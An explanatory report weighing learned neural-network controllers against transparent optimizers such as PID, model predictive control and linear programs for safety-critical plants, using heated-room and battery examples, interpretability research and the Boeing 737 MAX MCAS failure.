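# Should learned controllers replace transparent optimizers in safety-critical roles?

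## How optimizers and learned policies choose control actions

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system, which engineers call the plant, and sets that system's inputs. The plant may be a chemical reactor, a drone, a power grid or a heated room. Many controllers follow simple rules written by people. Some, called transparent optimizers, compute each action by optimization, using a model of the plant, an objective and a list of limits that people can inspect. Over the past decade, learned controllers have also moved from research into practice. A learned controller chooses actions using a policy, which is a rule that maps measurements to actions. The policy comes from fitting a function, usually a neural network, to data or simulated experience. It is often opaque, meaning that a competent engineer cannot trace its actions back to reasons and check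 them.

For an office heater, whether a learned controller should replace an optimizer is mostly a question of cost and convenience. The decision is harder when a wrong action can injure people. Each type of controller chooses actions the same way in both settings, and the heater is the easier example to understand.

### Feedback in a heated room

A simple example is a room with an electric heater on a winter night, when the outdoor air is at 0 °C. Every 15 minutes, the controller reads the room temperature and sets the heater's power between 0 (off) and 1 (full). In each 15-minute step, the room cools by 2% of the difference between its temperature and the outdoor temperature, and the heater at full power adds 0.6 °C. At 20 °C, the room loses 0.4 °C per step, so holding that temperature takes two thirds of full power.

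The simplest controller is a timer that switches the heater on at six and off at nine. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook on computers that run physical equipment, calls this open loop because settings fixed in advance govern the output and no measurement comes back. In a closed loop, the output affects the input, which engineers call feedback. A sensor measures the temperature, the controller compares it with a setpoint (the desired value, say 20 °C), and an actuator, here the heater, acts on the plant (the system being controlled).

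A household thermostat closes the loop with a fixed rule: heater on below 19.5 °C, off above 20.5 °C. Anyone can state in advance what it will do. PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative, is smoother and hardly less simple. Write $e(k)$ for the setpoint minus the measured temperature at step $k$. The heater power is then

$$u(k)=K_P\,e(k)+K_I\sum_{j\le k}e(j)+K_D\,[e(k)-e(k-1)]$$

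so the correction depends on the present error, the accumulated error and the change in the error, each with a weight that an engineer chooses. Suppose each degree of error calls for half of full power and the other two weights are zero. The room settles at 18.75 °C and stays there, because only an error of 1.25 °C drives the heater hard enough to match the losses. The accumulated term removes this shortfall, since the sum keeps growing for as long as any error persists. The third term cuts power back when the temperature is climbing fast, which limits overshoot.

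PID controllers do not use a forecast. *From Shadow to Light* (Vahidi-Moghaddam, Haeri Boroujeni et al., 2025) compares PID to driving in thick fog with only the car directly ahead in view, and predictive control to driving on a clear day. The analogy slightly overstates the foresight of predictive control, because its forecasts are only as accurate as its model.

### Optimizing at every step

Suppose the room is at 17 °C overnight and people arriving at eight want it at 20 °C. A PID controller whose setpoint rises at eight starts heating at eight. But warming the room by three degrees takes thirteen 15-minute steps at full power, so the heater has to start at 4:45. Calculating that start time requires a model of how the room heats up.

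Model predictive control (MPC) uses the model to solve a short planning problem at every step. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of graduate lecture notes, gives a general version that reduces to this:

$$\min_{u(0),\dots,u(N-1)}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell\big(x(k),u(k)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x(k+1)=f\big(x(k),u(k)\big),\qquad g\big(x(k),u(k)\big)\le 0$$

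Here $x(k)$ is the state of the plant $k$ steps from now (for the room, its temperature), $u(k)$ is the input, and $N$ is the number of steps in the plan. The value of $x(0)$ comes from the latest measurement. The cost $\ell$ might be the price of electricity plus a penalty for discomfort. The model $f$ is the heat calculation above, $x(k+1)=0.98\,x(k)+0.6\,u(k)$. The limits $g$ keep the power between 0 and 1 and require at least 20 °C from eight o'clock on.

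The controller solves for the whole sequence of inputs but applies only the first. Fifteen minutes later, it measures and solves again. The rest of each plan is a forecast that the next solution replaces. MPC is therefore a form of feedback, even though each plan on its own is open loop.

An optimizer can be written out in full and still be wrong. If the room's optimizer plans only one hour ahead, its calculation doesn't include the eight o'clock requirement until seven. Four steps at full power then bring the room only to about 18 °C, so the problem has no solution. Lee makes the same point with a cart that travels at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The cart needs 0.25 metres to stop, so if only 0.15 metres remain before the required clearance from a wall, replanning can't stop it in time.

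With a horizon of one step, the optimizer fails by leaving the heater off at every step, unless a temperature limit forces it on. The sum counts only the current temperature, which the heater can no longer change, and the price of power, which is lowest when the heater uses none. Lee derives this result for an unstable system and shows the usual remedy, which is to add a penalty on the state at the end of the plan.

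Model mismatch is the difference between the controller's model and the real plant. Suppose someone opens a window and the loss rate rises from 2% to 3%. Starting from 17 °C at full power, the model predicts 17.26 °C at the next step, but the thermometer shows 17.09 °C. The next plan starts from the true temperature but still uses the wrong loss rate, so its forecasts stay too warm until a person or an estimation routine corrects the rate. Full power now balances the losses at exactly 20 °C, so the room approaches that temperature but never reaches it. As Lee puts it, "Predicted feasibility is not physical safety." An engineer who logs the 0.17 °C gap has an early sign that the model, the sensor or the timing is off.

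### Learning the policy beforehand

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the objective in a form equivalent to

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r\big(x(k),u(k)\big)\right]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is typically a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. The reward $r$ can be the negative of the cost $\ell$, in which case the room's optimizer and the learned policy have the same objective. The expectation averages over the randomness in the weather, the sensor noise and the policy's own exploration. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per quarter-hour, a reward about 17 hours away counts half as much as an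 immediate one.

To train the room's policy, an engineer might start with a network with arbitrary weights and have it run the heater through many simulated winters, with some randomness in its choices. After each batch of experience, the training algorithm shifts the weights so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable. This update uses the probabilities of the actions the policy took and the rewards that followed. Because it does not need the plant's equations, it works with simulators whose physics is not smooth enough to differentiate, and it can work directly on hardware.

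Engineers call this kind of RL model-free because the learning algorithm needs no model. The name can mislead, because a policy trained in simulation still learns from the simulator's model. If the window was shut in every simulated winter, training did not prepare the policy for an open one. The standard remedy is domain randomization, which varies the loss rate, the heater's strength and the sensor noise between simulated winters so that the policy tolerates differences between the simulation and reality. Lee cautions that this tolerance extends to the variations represented in training and is not guaranteed beyond them. Domain randomization also reduces performance somewhat, and Schoellig and colleagues find that reduction hard to characterize in advance.

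The RL objective has no equivalent of the constraint $g\le 0$. A designer can build the heater's power range into the network's output, but the requirement of 20 °C at eight normally enters as a penalty, which the policy may trade off against other goals. In their comparison of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free RL as "none intrinsic". MPC can have guarantees, but only under certain conditions. The standard proof that a solvable planning problem stays solvable assumes that the model is exact and that each plan must end in a suitable region.

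The biggest practical difference is when the computing happens. The room's optimizer solves 96 planning problems a day for as long as it runs. The learned policy did nearly all of its computing before installation, and each of its 96 daily decisions takes one quick pass through a network. This difference hardly matters for a room, but it matters for a legged robot, which has far less time to compute each action. Lee describes a humanoid whose MPC revises its plan about 90 times a second, which leaves about 11 milliseconds to estimate the state, solve the problem and send the command. When the solver fails or runs late, the controller needs a prepared fallback, and repeating the last command is not always safe.

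In exchange, the optimizer's designer can easily change the limits after the controller is built. If the landlord caps the heater at 80% of full power, someone edits one number in $g$ and the next plan stays within the cap. The learned policy needs retraining unless its designers made the cap one of its inputs.

In practice, engineers combine learning with conventional control. They put a learned model inside model predictive control (MPC), train a network to imitate an MPC controller that is too slow to run in real time, or let a learning algorithm choose the three gains of a PID controller. A PID controller tuned this way is learned but entirely readable, so a learned controller need not be opaque. There are also several kinds of transparency.

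### Safety-critical roles and the layers of control

A control role is safety-critical when failure in it can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. This definition follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other security and law-enforcement bodies. In the guidance, "safety" means functional safety, which concerns systems that can physically harm people or property, such as those that operate dams, treat wastewater or direct traffic.

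Whether a controller is safety-critical depends on its role. The same heater controller affects comfort in a meeting room but is safety-critical in a ward for premature babies. The harm can also occur far from the controller. NIST describes a possible chain of failures in which a lost communications link takes a large generator offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that reaches water treatment and pipelines.

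Industrial plants divide control into layers. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists four: field devices such as sensors and valves, regulatory control, advanced process control, and production control. Each regulatory loop holds one quantity at its setpoint, usually with PID. If the room were one of two hundred in a heated building, each room would have its own regulatory loop. A supervisory layer above these loops would choose their setpoints, perhaps every hour, from the weather forecast and the electricity price. MPC is commonly used at this level. The upper layers run more slowly than the lower ones, and the output of one loop becomes the setpoint of the loop beneath it.

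Protection is separate from this hierarchy. In the building, a cutout disconnects a heater whose casing overheats, whatever the controller has commanded. In a chemical plant, a safety instrumented system uses sensors, logic and valves to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. NIST notes that some vendors combine this system with the ordinary control system in one product, but the protective part must still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems.

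So "replace the optimizer with a learned policy" describes at least three different proposals:

- **In a regulatory loop**, the policy moves valves or motors directly, within seconds or less. The incumbent is usually PID, so a victory over MPC would not settle the matter.
- **In the supervisory layer**, the policy chooses setpoints while the loops below and the protection system stay in place. A bad choice is often expensive before it is dangerous, although a poor setpoint can hold a plant close to its limits for hours.
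- **In the protection system**, the policy decides whether to shut down. It would displace a threshold that an inspector can read in a minute, and nothing automatic may stand behind it.

Operators have so far used machine learning for more limited tasks. In CISA's list of uses by layer, models mostly detect anomalies, predict maintenance needs or advise operators. However, the entry for the layer closest to the equipment also includes lightweight models for balancing loads and keeping a process in a known safe state.

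Many plants also use controllers that are not optimizers. According to the lecture slides *Supervisory control*, refineries and petrochemical plants use MPC, but it is much less common overall than engineers expected around 1990, and manual control is still widespread. In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, Skogestad (2023) disputes that MPC can solve all control problems and defends the simple elements that industry already combines, such as selectors. If one loop sets heater power at 70% to keep a room warm and another limits it to 50% to protect the building's fuse, a minimum selector passes on the 50%. The selector does no optimization, and its logic is easy to follow. An argument against opaque controllers therefore does not depend on MPC being the best alternative everywhere.

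### The case for optimizers, and the case against

The argument for keeping transparent optimizers in safety-critical roles has four premises:

1. Optimizers perform about as well as learned policies wherever engineers can build them.
2. Engineers can recognize the exceptions in advance.
3. Opacity makes assurance costly: establishing what a learned policy will do takes far more work, and leaves more doubt.
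4. Operators can have most of the benefit of learning without giving an opaque policy final authority, for instance by placing a safety filter, which checks and if necessary changes each action, between the policy and the plant.

Therefore optimizers should be the default, and whoever proposes an opaque policy for such a role carries the burden of proof.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. It also requires a value judgement that the burden of assuring a learned policy outweighs any performance lost by defaulting to an optimizer. That judgement is easy to grant if the two perform almost equally well, but it is the whole dispute if the learned policy prevents accidents that the optimizer does not. The phrase "wherever engineers can build them" can also make the first premise true by definition, if each time an optimizer loses to a learned policy, someone declares that a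 proper optimizer could not have been built there. The premise is testable only if its defenders name the exceptions before they see the results.

CISA takes a position close to this report's conclusion. It advises operators to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before they turn to AI, to keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. This guidance shows where cautious institutions stand, but it is not evidence about performance because it does not compare controllers.

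The opposing case begins with systems that nobody can model well. Vahidi-Moghaddam and colleagues name soft robots, vehicles in unstructured surroundings, fluid systems and tasks with a person in the loop. Lee adds walking and manipulation, where feet and fingers stick, slip and strike, and the optimizer has to make a discrete choice at each change of contact under a tight deadline. Schoellig and colleagues, who want control theory and learning combined, say learning broadens the range of systems and tasks that control can handle. If many of the important safety-critical roles involve such systems and tasks, a default that works everywhere else is less useful than it sounds.

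An optimizer may choose poor actions even with a decent model. Engineers usually fit the model first, to minimize prediction error, and design the controller afterwards. Vahidi-Moghaddam and colleagues argue that the model with the smallest prediction error may not yield the best control, so a method that goes straight from data to actions may do better. An optimizer can also favor the very actions whose outcomes its model predicts too optimistically. Both points are sound, but they establish only possibilities, and a policy trained in a faulty simulator can exploit the simulator's faults just as well.

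Defenders of learned controllers can also question how transparent optimizers are. A real-time optimizer for a nonlinear plant usually runs only a few iterations from the previous solution and rarely finishes solving its problem, so its behaviour depends on stored solver data as well as the current measurement. An inspector therefore can't determine that behaviour from the objective and limits alone. The compromise in the fourth premise may also fail where it matters most, because a filter needs some model of the plant to predict which actions lead to unsafe states. Where models are poor, the filter will either let bad actions through or block so many good ones that little of the benefit remains.

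Finally, keeping the optimizer by default can also harm people. If a learned controller would recover from gusts, skids or voltage swings that the optimizer can't handle, people will be hurt while the paperwork is incomplete, and they matter as much as those whom an unexplained action might injure. On this view, the role should go to whichever controller causes less harm in realistic tests, with wider margins of error for an opaque controller.

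## What makes a controller transparent

People who call a controller transparent may mean any of five properties, and a controller can have some of them without the others. In the heated room, they are:

- a written objective, such as the price of electricity plus a penalty for discomfort;
- an inspectable model, in which anyone can read that the room loses 2% of the temperature difference per step and check that figure with a thermometer;
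- traceable decisions, so that an engineer can start from one heater setting and work back to the measurements and rules behind it;
- a provable guarantee, for example that a room starting above 18 °C stays there as long as the outdoor air is above −10 °C and the heater works;
- editable requirements, so that the landlord's cap of 80% power takes effect without anyone rebuilding the rest.

The room's PID controller has no model and no objective beyond its setpoint, but anyone can retrace its decisions with a calculator. A policy trained by reinforcement learning starts from a written reward function and often a simulator's model. Both are used in training, but neither appears in the finished network, which may even optimize for something other than the reward. Outsiders who read the published reward function therefore learn what the designers rewarded, but not how the trained policy behaves.

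A guarantee doesn't require readability either. Schoellig and colleagues list networks that imitate an MPC controller and still respect its limits. The designers either leave enough margin to absorb the network's errors or add a final step that moves each output back into the permitted range. Nobody can read such a network, but the proof holds under its assumptions. A hand-tuned PID loop on a strongly nonlinear reactor is readable but has no such guarantee. Brandner and Lucia (2025) point out in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* that the theory behind PID assumes linear dynamics, and that engineers can enforce a temperature limit only indirectly, through tuning.

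### Learned does not mean opaque

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Neither reason has much to do with whether an algorithm learned the model from data.

The thermostat is handwritten and readable, and the room's neural policy is learned and opaque. The other two combinations are less familiar, and Rudin's examples of them come from criminal justice. The CORELS algorithm learned a readable list of three if-then rules from Florida records. The rules predict whether someone will be arrested within two years, using only age, sex and the number of prior offenses. They are as simple as a rule of thumb, but the algorithm found them by minimizing the fraction of wrong predictions plus a penalty $\lambda$ for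 each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, is opaque even though experts designed it by hand. It is based on surveys with more than 130 factors, and its owner treats the formula as a trade secret. Rudin infers from the documentation that people could understand the formula if the company published it. She also finds that COMPAS is about as accurate on the Florida data as a short list of rules learned from data.

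Controllers also vary in how easy they are to read. In *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems*, Ruddick (2026) draws the same battery strategy as three types of model common in machine learning. The battery charges at 1 kW when a sensor detects sunlight and discharges at 1 kW otherwise. All three models behave identically, so they differ only in how much work it takes a reader to discover the strategy. Ruddick has also trained readable decision trees to manage energy in houses. Brandner and Lucia's controller is a mixed case, in which a neural network sets the parameters of a readable recipe for a reactor.

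### A battery as a linear program

A battery that trades electricity is small enough to audit by hand. The price is 30 euros per MWh in the first hour, then 10, 50 and 40. The battery can charge or discharge at up to 1 MW, holds 1.5 MWh, starts empty and loses no energy. Let $x_t$ be the energy sold in hour $t$, negative when the battery charges, and let $s_t$ be the energy stored at the end of that hour, both in MWh. The optimizer solves

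$$\max\ 30x_1+10x_2+50x_3+40x_4$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad s_t=s_{t-1}-x_t,\quad s_0=0,\quad -1\le x_t\le 1,\quad 0\le s_t\le 1.5$$

This is a linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are all linear. The table gives the best plan, and the best plan if 0.5 MWh must also remain at the end.

| Hour | Price (€/MWh) | Sold (MWh) | Stored (MWh) | Sold, with reserve | Stored, with reserve |
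|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | −1 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Profit | | €45 | | €25 | |

An auditor needn't trust the software that produced the plan. Since $x_1+x_2=-s_2$ and $x_3+x_4=s_2-s_4$, the profit of any plan equals

$$10\,s_2-20\,x_2+10\,x_3-40\,s_4$$

In this form, each term has an obvious upper limit. Storage can't exceed 1.5 MWh, so $10s_2$ is at most 15. The battery can charge by at most 1 MWh in the second hour, which caps $-20x_2$ at 20, and it can sell at most 1 MWh in the third, which caps $10x_3$ at 10. The last term is at most zero because the battery can't end below empty. So no plan can earn more than 45 euros, and the plan in the table earns exactly that.

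The coefficients in the rearranged formula are shadow prices. A constraint's shadow price is the rate at which the best achievable profit rises as the constraint loosens. Extra capacity is worth 10 euros per MWh, because the battery could buy energy at 30 in the first hour and sell it at 40 in the fourth. This price holds up to 2 MWh. Beyond that, the power limit prevents the battery from using the extra capacity.

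To add the reserve, someone changes the constraint $s_4\ge 0$ to $s_4\ge 0.5$. Energy left at the end has a shadow price of 40 euros per MWh, so the ceiling falls by 20 euros to 25 euros, and the battery skips its last sale. The owner can now ask whether half a MWh of backup is worth 20 euros.

The prices also explain why the battery buys at 30 in the first hour, which looks like a mistake because the price falls to 10 an hour later. The battery can take in only 1 MWh during the cheap hour, and energy bought at 30 still sells at 40.

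Now suppose a trained neural network produces the same schedule. To find what the reserve costs, engineers could train policies with and without the rule and compare their earnings. They would need several runs of each because training involves chance, and a difference of 20 euros would stand out only if the runs varied by much less. The value of capacity is harder to measure because going from 1.5 to 1.6 MWh adds one euro to the best profit, which variation between runs could easily hide. Training more policies also wouldn't establish an upper limit on what another policy could earn.

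To learn why the network charges in the first hour, the auditor could raise that hour's price and note the price at which charging stops. An optimal policy stops at 40 euros. This is a good test, but it covers only the prices tried. If each price can be any whole number of euros from 0 to 100, four hourly prices have about 104 million combinations, which a computer can test. Twenty-four hourly prices have about $10^{48}$, which is too many to test.

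Some RL methods also train a second network to estimate future reward. The slope of that estimate with respect to stored energy approximates the 40-euro price, but there is no proof that it is accurate. The quickest way to get reliable prices would be to solve the linear program, but those prices would describe the trading problem and wouldn't explain why the network acts as it does.

### When the written problem misleads

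The plan for the four-hour battery has 16 inequalities, and four of them bind, meaning that the plan is exactly at those limits. A plan for 1,000 batteries over 24 hours has 96,000 inequalities. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once, so no one will grasp the whole list. But a few lines of code generate all 96,000, and the solver reports which ones bind and how much slightly relaxing each would improve the plan. An engineer can use the binding inequalities to trace the reason for a surprising action.

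Yes-or-no decisions make an optimizer's choices harder to trace than the size of the problem does. If a generator must either stay off or run above some minimum, slightly loosening a limit may change nothing or may switch the generator on, and ordinary shadow prices no longer exist. The solver can still return a plan and a bound on how much better any other plan could be, but not always a short reason for the choice.

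An optimizer's objective can also misstate what its operator wants, which is a more awkward case for defenders of optimizers. Suppose a battery runs hot above 1 MWh and the operator wants to keep it from exceeding that level. An engineer adds a wear charge to every MWh sold, instead of writing the limit into the optimizer, and raises the charge until the behaviour looks right. At 12 euros, buying at 30 to sell at 40 is no longer profitable, and the battery stops at 1 MWh. Anyone reading the objective would conclude that wear costs 12 euros per MWh, which no one believes. If the last price is 45 one day instead of 40, the margin rises to 15 euros, more than the charge, and the battery fills up again.

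Engineers commonly tune weights this way, and Schoellig and colleagues describe algorithms that tune a controller's parameters automatically from a few trials on the hardware. The weights are then learned, even though the controller is still an optimizer. An auditor can at least see how much of one goal the controller will give up for another, and judge whether that trade-off is acceptable. But a written objective shows what the designers intended only if they chose the weights for the reasons they give.

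An optimizer also tends to choose actions whose value its model overestimates. Suppose the real battery returns only 70% of the energy it takes in, while the model assumes no losses. The half MWh bought in the first hour costs 15 euros and yields 0.35 MWh, which sells for 14 euros. The trade loses 1 euro, although the model predicted a profit of 5.

This problem can arise in any search over imperfect predictions. Imagine ten plans of equal true value, and a model that independently misjudges each by one euro, up or down with equal probability. The errors average out to zero, but the optimizer picks a plan with the highest predicted value, and that plan is overrated in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Engineers say that the optimizer exploits its model, though the effect requires no intent. Searching more plans makes the problem worse.

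A more accurate model would reduce the problem, but Brandner and Lucia note that detailed models of chemical processes can make the optimization too slow to run in real time. A written model still provides a prediction to compare with the electricity meter's reading, and in the example that comparison reveals the loss on the first day.

MPC with a neural network as its model keeps only some of the five properties. The objective and the limits are still written down and editable, but the model is no longer inspectable, and any decision can be traced back only as far as the network's forecast. An engineer can see that the heater came on because the forecast for eight o'clock was too low, but not why it was low. Guarantees require a bound on the network's error, and the stability proofs that Schoellig and colleagues list require limits on how sharply the network's output can change with its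 input.

Such a controller is still easier to check than a neural policy. An engineer can soon compare a forecast with the thermometer reading, but no instrument can measure whether 60% was the right heater setting. A small average error offers only limited reassurance, though, because the optimizer's search can lead to unusual inputs where training data were sparse and the forecast is far too favorable.

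### Readable logic that failed

MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, was simple enough that the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes it in a paragraph. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS read the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If the reading exceeded a threshold, the software moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches. If the reading was still high, the software pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

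On both flights, a sensor gave a false high reading. The two sensors differed by about 20° on the Lion Air aircraft and by 59° on the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the flaw survived. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. Boeing's earlier version for a military tanker used both and could act only once per activation. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could defeat the system. Three months later, Boeing raised the maximum stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

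Boeing tested the effect of an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, but according to the NTSB, the tests moved the stabilizer directly and did not include the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The pilots therefore never faced the stall warning and the conflicting speed and altitude alerts that came with the sensor fault. One Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic, but the committee's staff found no sign that Boeing told the regulator. Boeing also obtained permission to delete MCAS from the pilots' manual, so most of the people flying the aircraft did not know about its logic, even though that logic was readable.

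MCAS shows that readable logic can be unsafe, but not that an opaque policy would have been safer, and its repair suggests the opposite. Air101 (2019), an aviation site, reported a regulator's testimony that the revised software would compare both sensors, stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Anyone can check that this rule would have kept MCAS off on both flights, because the sensors differed by 20 degrees on one and 59 on the other. Readable logic is also easy to edit, but a change that takes a minute may still need months of safety analysis. That ease of editing had allowed Boeing to quadruple the software's authority, and the committee's staff cite a review that found some certification documents were never updated to match the redesign.

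### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that designers of high-stakes systems should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, partly because simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the inputs are structured and meaningful. In a project to predict electrical failures across New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, which led them to correct the data and drop false assumptions. The most accurate models at the end were sparse. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), in which Rudin and co-authors restate the case, concedes that extremely simple models are almost always somewhat less accurate.

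An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a readable model with the same behaviour, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation agreed with the heater's neural policy 90% of the time, it would misdescribe about 10 of the 96 decisions made each day, and the engineer wouldn't know which ones. Even an explanation that predicts the output correctly may cite inputs that the model never used.

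Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, offer a way to test this objection. They rebuild a model's predictions using only its explanation, then check how closely the rebuilt predictions match the model's on new data. Across 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic ones, the best explanation method depended on how the inputs were related. SHAP, which divides each prediction among its inputs, did best on real data with related inputs. When the inputs were independent, it did slightly worse than curves showing the average prediction at each value of one input. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, some widely used quality measures scored the damaged versions above the intact ones. An engineer who relies on explanations therefore has to check the explanation method as well as the controller, and a good score on a standard measure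 may not be sufficient.

Readable models can take longer to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds that those built to be sparse take significantly longer to train. Rudin expects this and answers that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes role. The line between interpretable and black-box models is also shifting. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network that makes its predictions interpretable with sparse autoencoders, which break its internal activity into separate components. The network matched the black-box baselines on two datasets and fell slightly behind XGBoost, a widely used black-box method, on four others.

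The most damaging evidence against transparency is that it can make people worse at correcting a model's errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. Participants who saw a formula with only two inputs were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model's large errors on odd apartments, such as those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The difference essentially disappeared when the screen flagged those apartments as unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people.

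The participants were members of the public, not engineers with weeks to study a design, so the result is more informative about operators at a screen than about auditors. A short alarm that two sensors disagree may help operators more than a full view of the equations.

Rudin's evidence also comes from prediction, where a wrong forecast about one person does not change the next person's record. A controller's action does affect its next measurement, so two policies that agree in 99% of situations can still lead to very different states. Rudin also acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, on which many drones and cars depend. The case for interpretable models is a good reason to look for a readable controller before accepting an opaque one, but it does not guarantee that the search will succeed.

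Rudin's two policy proposals fit that reading. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, which is milder, would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Both rules would depend on how seriously the organization had tried to build an interpretable model, and Rudin doubts that comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 is a fair test of interpretable models.

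## What counts as a fair comparison

Rudin's worry about comparing mismatched methods applies to controllers too. If a learned policy cuts a heating bill by 20%, the policy may be good, or the controller it replaced may have been poor. To find out which, a reader needs results from several other controllers, both weak and strong, on the same plant with the same weather and prices.

### A ladder of baselines

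A baseline is a controller that researchers use as a yardstick for another one. Five kinds form a ladder, in rough order of strength:

1. no control, such as an idle battery or a heater at a constant setting;
2. the existing rule, whatever the plant runs on today;
3. a tuned PID loop, or another simple controller whose settings someone has optimized for the task;
4. MPC with realistic forecasts, meaning those that operators would have in service;
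5. an oracle, which has a perfect model and knows every future disturbance.

Nobody can install an oracle, but a simulated one shows how much room there is for improvement. For a cost $J$, the optimality gap is $J_{\text{policy}}-J_{\text{oracle}}$, often given as a percentage of $J_{\text{oracle}}$. The share of attainable improvement is

$$\frac{J_{\text{rule}}-J_{\text{policy}}}{J_{\text{rule}}-J_{\text{oracle}}}$$

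The share is 0 when the policy matches the rule, 1 when it matches the oracle, and negative when it does worse than the rule.

In the four-hour battery example, the comparison depends heavily on the choice of rule. The prices are 30, 10, 50 and 40 euros per MWh, and the linear program that earned 45 euros was an oracle, because it knew all four in advance. Suppose a learned policy buys 1 MWh at 10 euros and sells it at 50, for a profit of 40 euros. The controllers it is compared with perform as follows.

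| Controller | What it does | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Leaves the battery idle | €0 |
| Timer | Buys 1 MWh in the first hour, sells it in the last | €10 |
| Tuned price rule | Buys below €20, sells above €45 | €40 |
| MPC with a forecast of €28 for the last hour | Buys 1 MWh at 10, sells it at 50 | €40 |
| Oracle | Also buys 0.5 MWh at 30 and sells it at 40 | €45 |

The battery has no setpoint to hold, so the price rule replaces the PID loop. With $J$ as minus the profit, the policy captures 30 of the 35 euros between the timer and the oracle, or 86%. When MPC replaces the timer as the baseline, the policy captures none of the 5 euros between MPC and the oracle. Both figures are correct, but an abstract that gave only the first would mislead readers.

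Those last 5 euros are only loosely "attainable". MPC missed them because its forecast for the last hour was too low, and another controller with the same forecast could get them only by luck or by learning that such forecasts tend to run low. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) measure the relative cost difference between MPC and the oracle in simulation, before anyone trains a policy, as $1-J_{\text{oracle}}/J_{\text{MPC}}$. If MPC costs 100 euros and the oracle 97, no policy can cut the bill by more than 3%.

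Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, built most of this ladder for a simulated office building in Brisbane. In one case, a learned policy decided when to charge and discharge a tank of chilled water. A week's electricity cost 3,727 Australian dollars without the tank, 3,437 with the policy and 3,077 with an oracle, so the policy captured 45% of the attainable saving. A rule based on the tariff's timetable reduced the cost to 3,583, and a tuned rule that limits peak demand reduced it to 3,492. If the first rule is the baseline, the policy captured 29% of the saving still attainable, and if the second is, it captured 13%. The comparison did not include MPC, so the policy's share against an MPC baseline is unknown.

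A controller can also capture a high share of the available improvement and still save very little. A policy that set the temperature of the building's chilled water captured all of the improvement available over a fixed setting, but this was only 10 kWh out of 5,606, or 0.18%. That is smaller than the 0.6% difference between two simulations of the same equipment. *Algorithmic Control Improves Residential Building Energy and EV Management* (Ullner, Zharova and Creutzig, 2025) likewise found, in nine real homes, that further optimization added little where the battery was already large.

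The order of the ladder isn't guaranteed. In the chilled-water case, two common rules used slightly more energy than the fixed setting. A controller's place also depends on how thoroughly it has been tuned. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller* (Dao, Nguyen and Le, 2026) showed this with simulated quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. None of the controllers was learned. With its original settings, sliding-mode control, which pushes hard towards the desired path whenever the drone strays from it, came last, with an average error of 1.105 metres. After the study tried 12 sets of settings for each method, sliding-mode control came first, at 0.115 metres. Its lead was partly due to a wider search range for one of its settings. With the same range as the others, it only tied with PID on a fresh set of flights.

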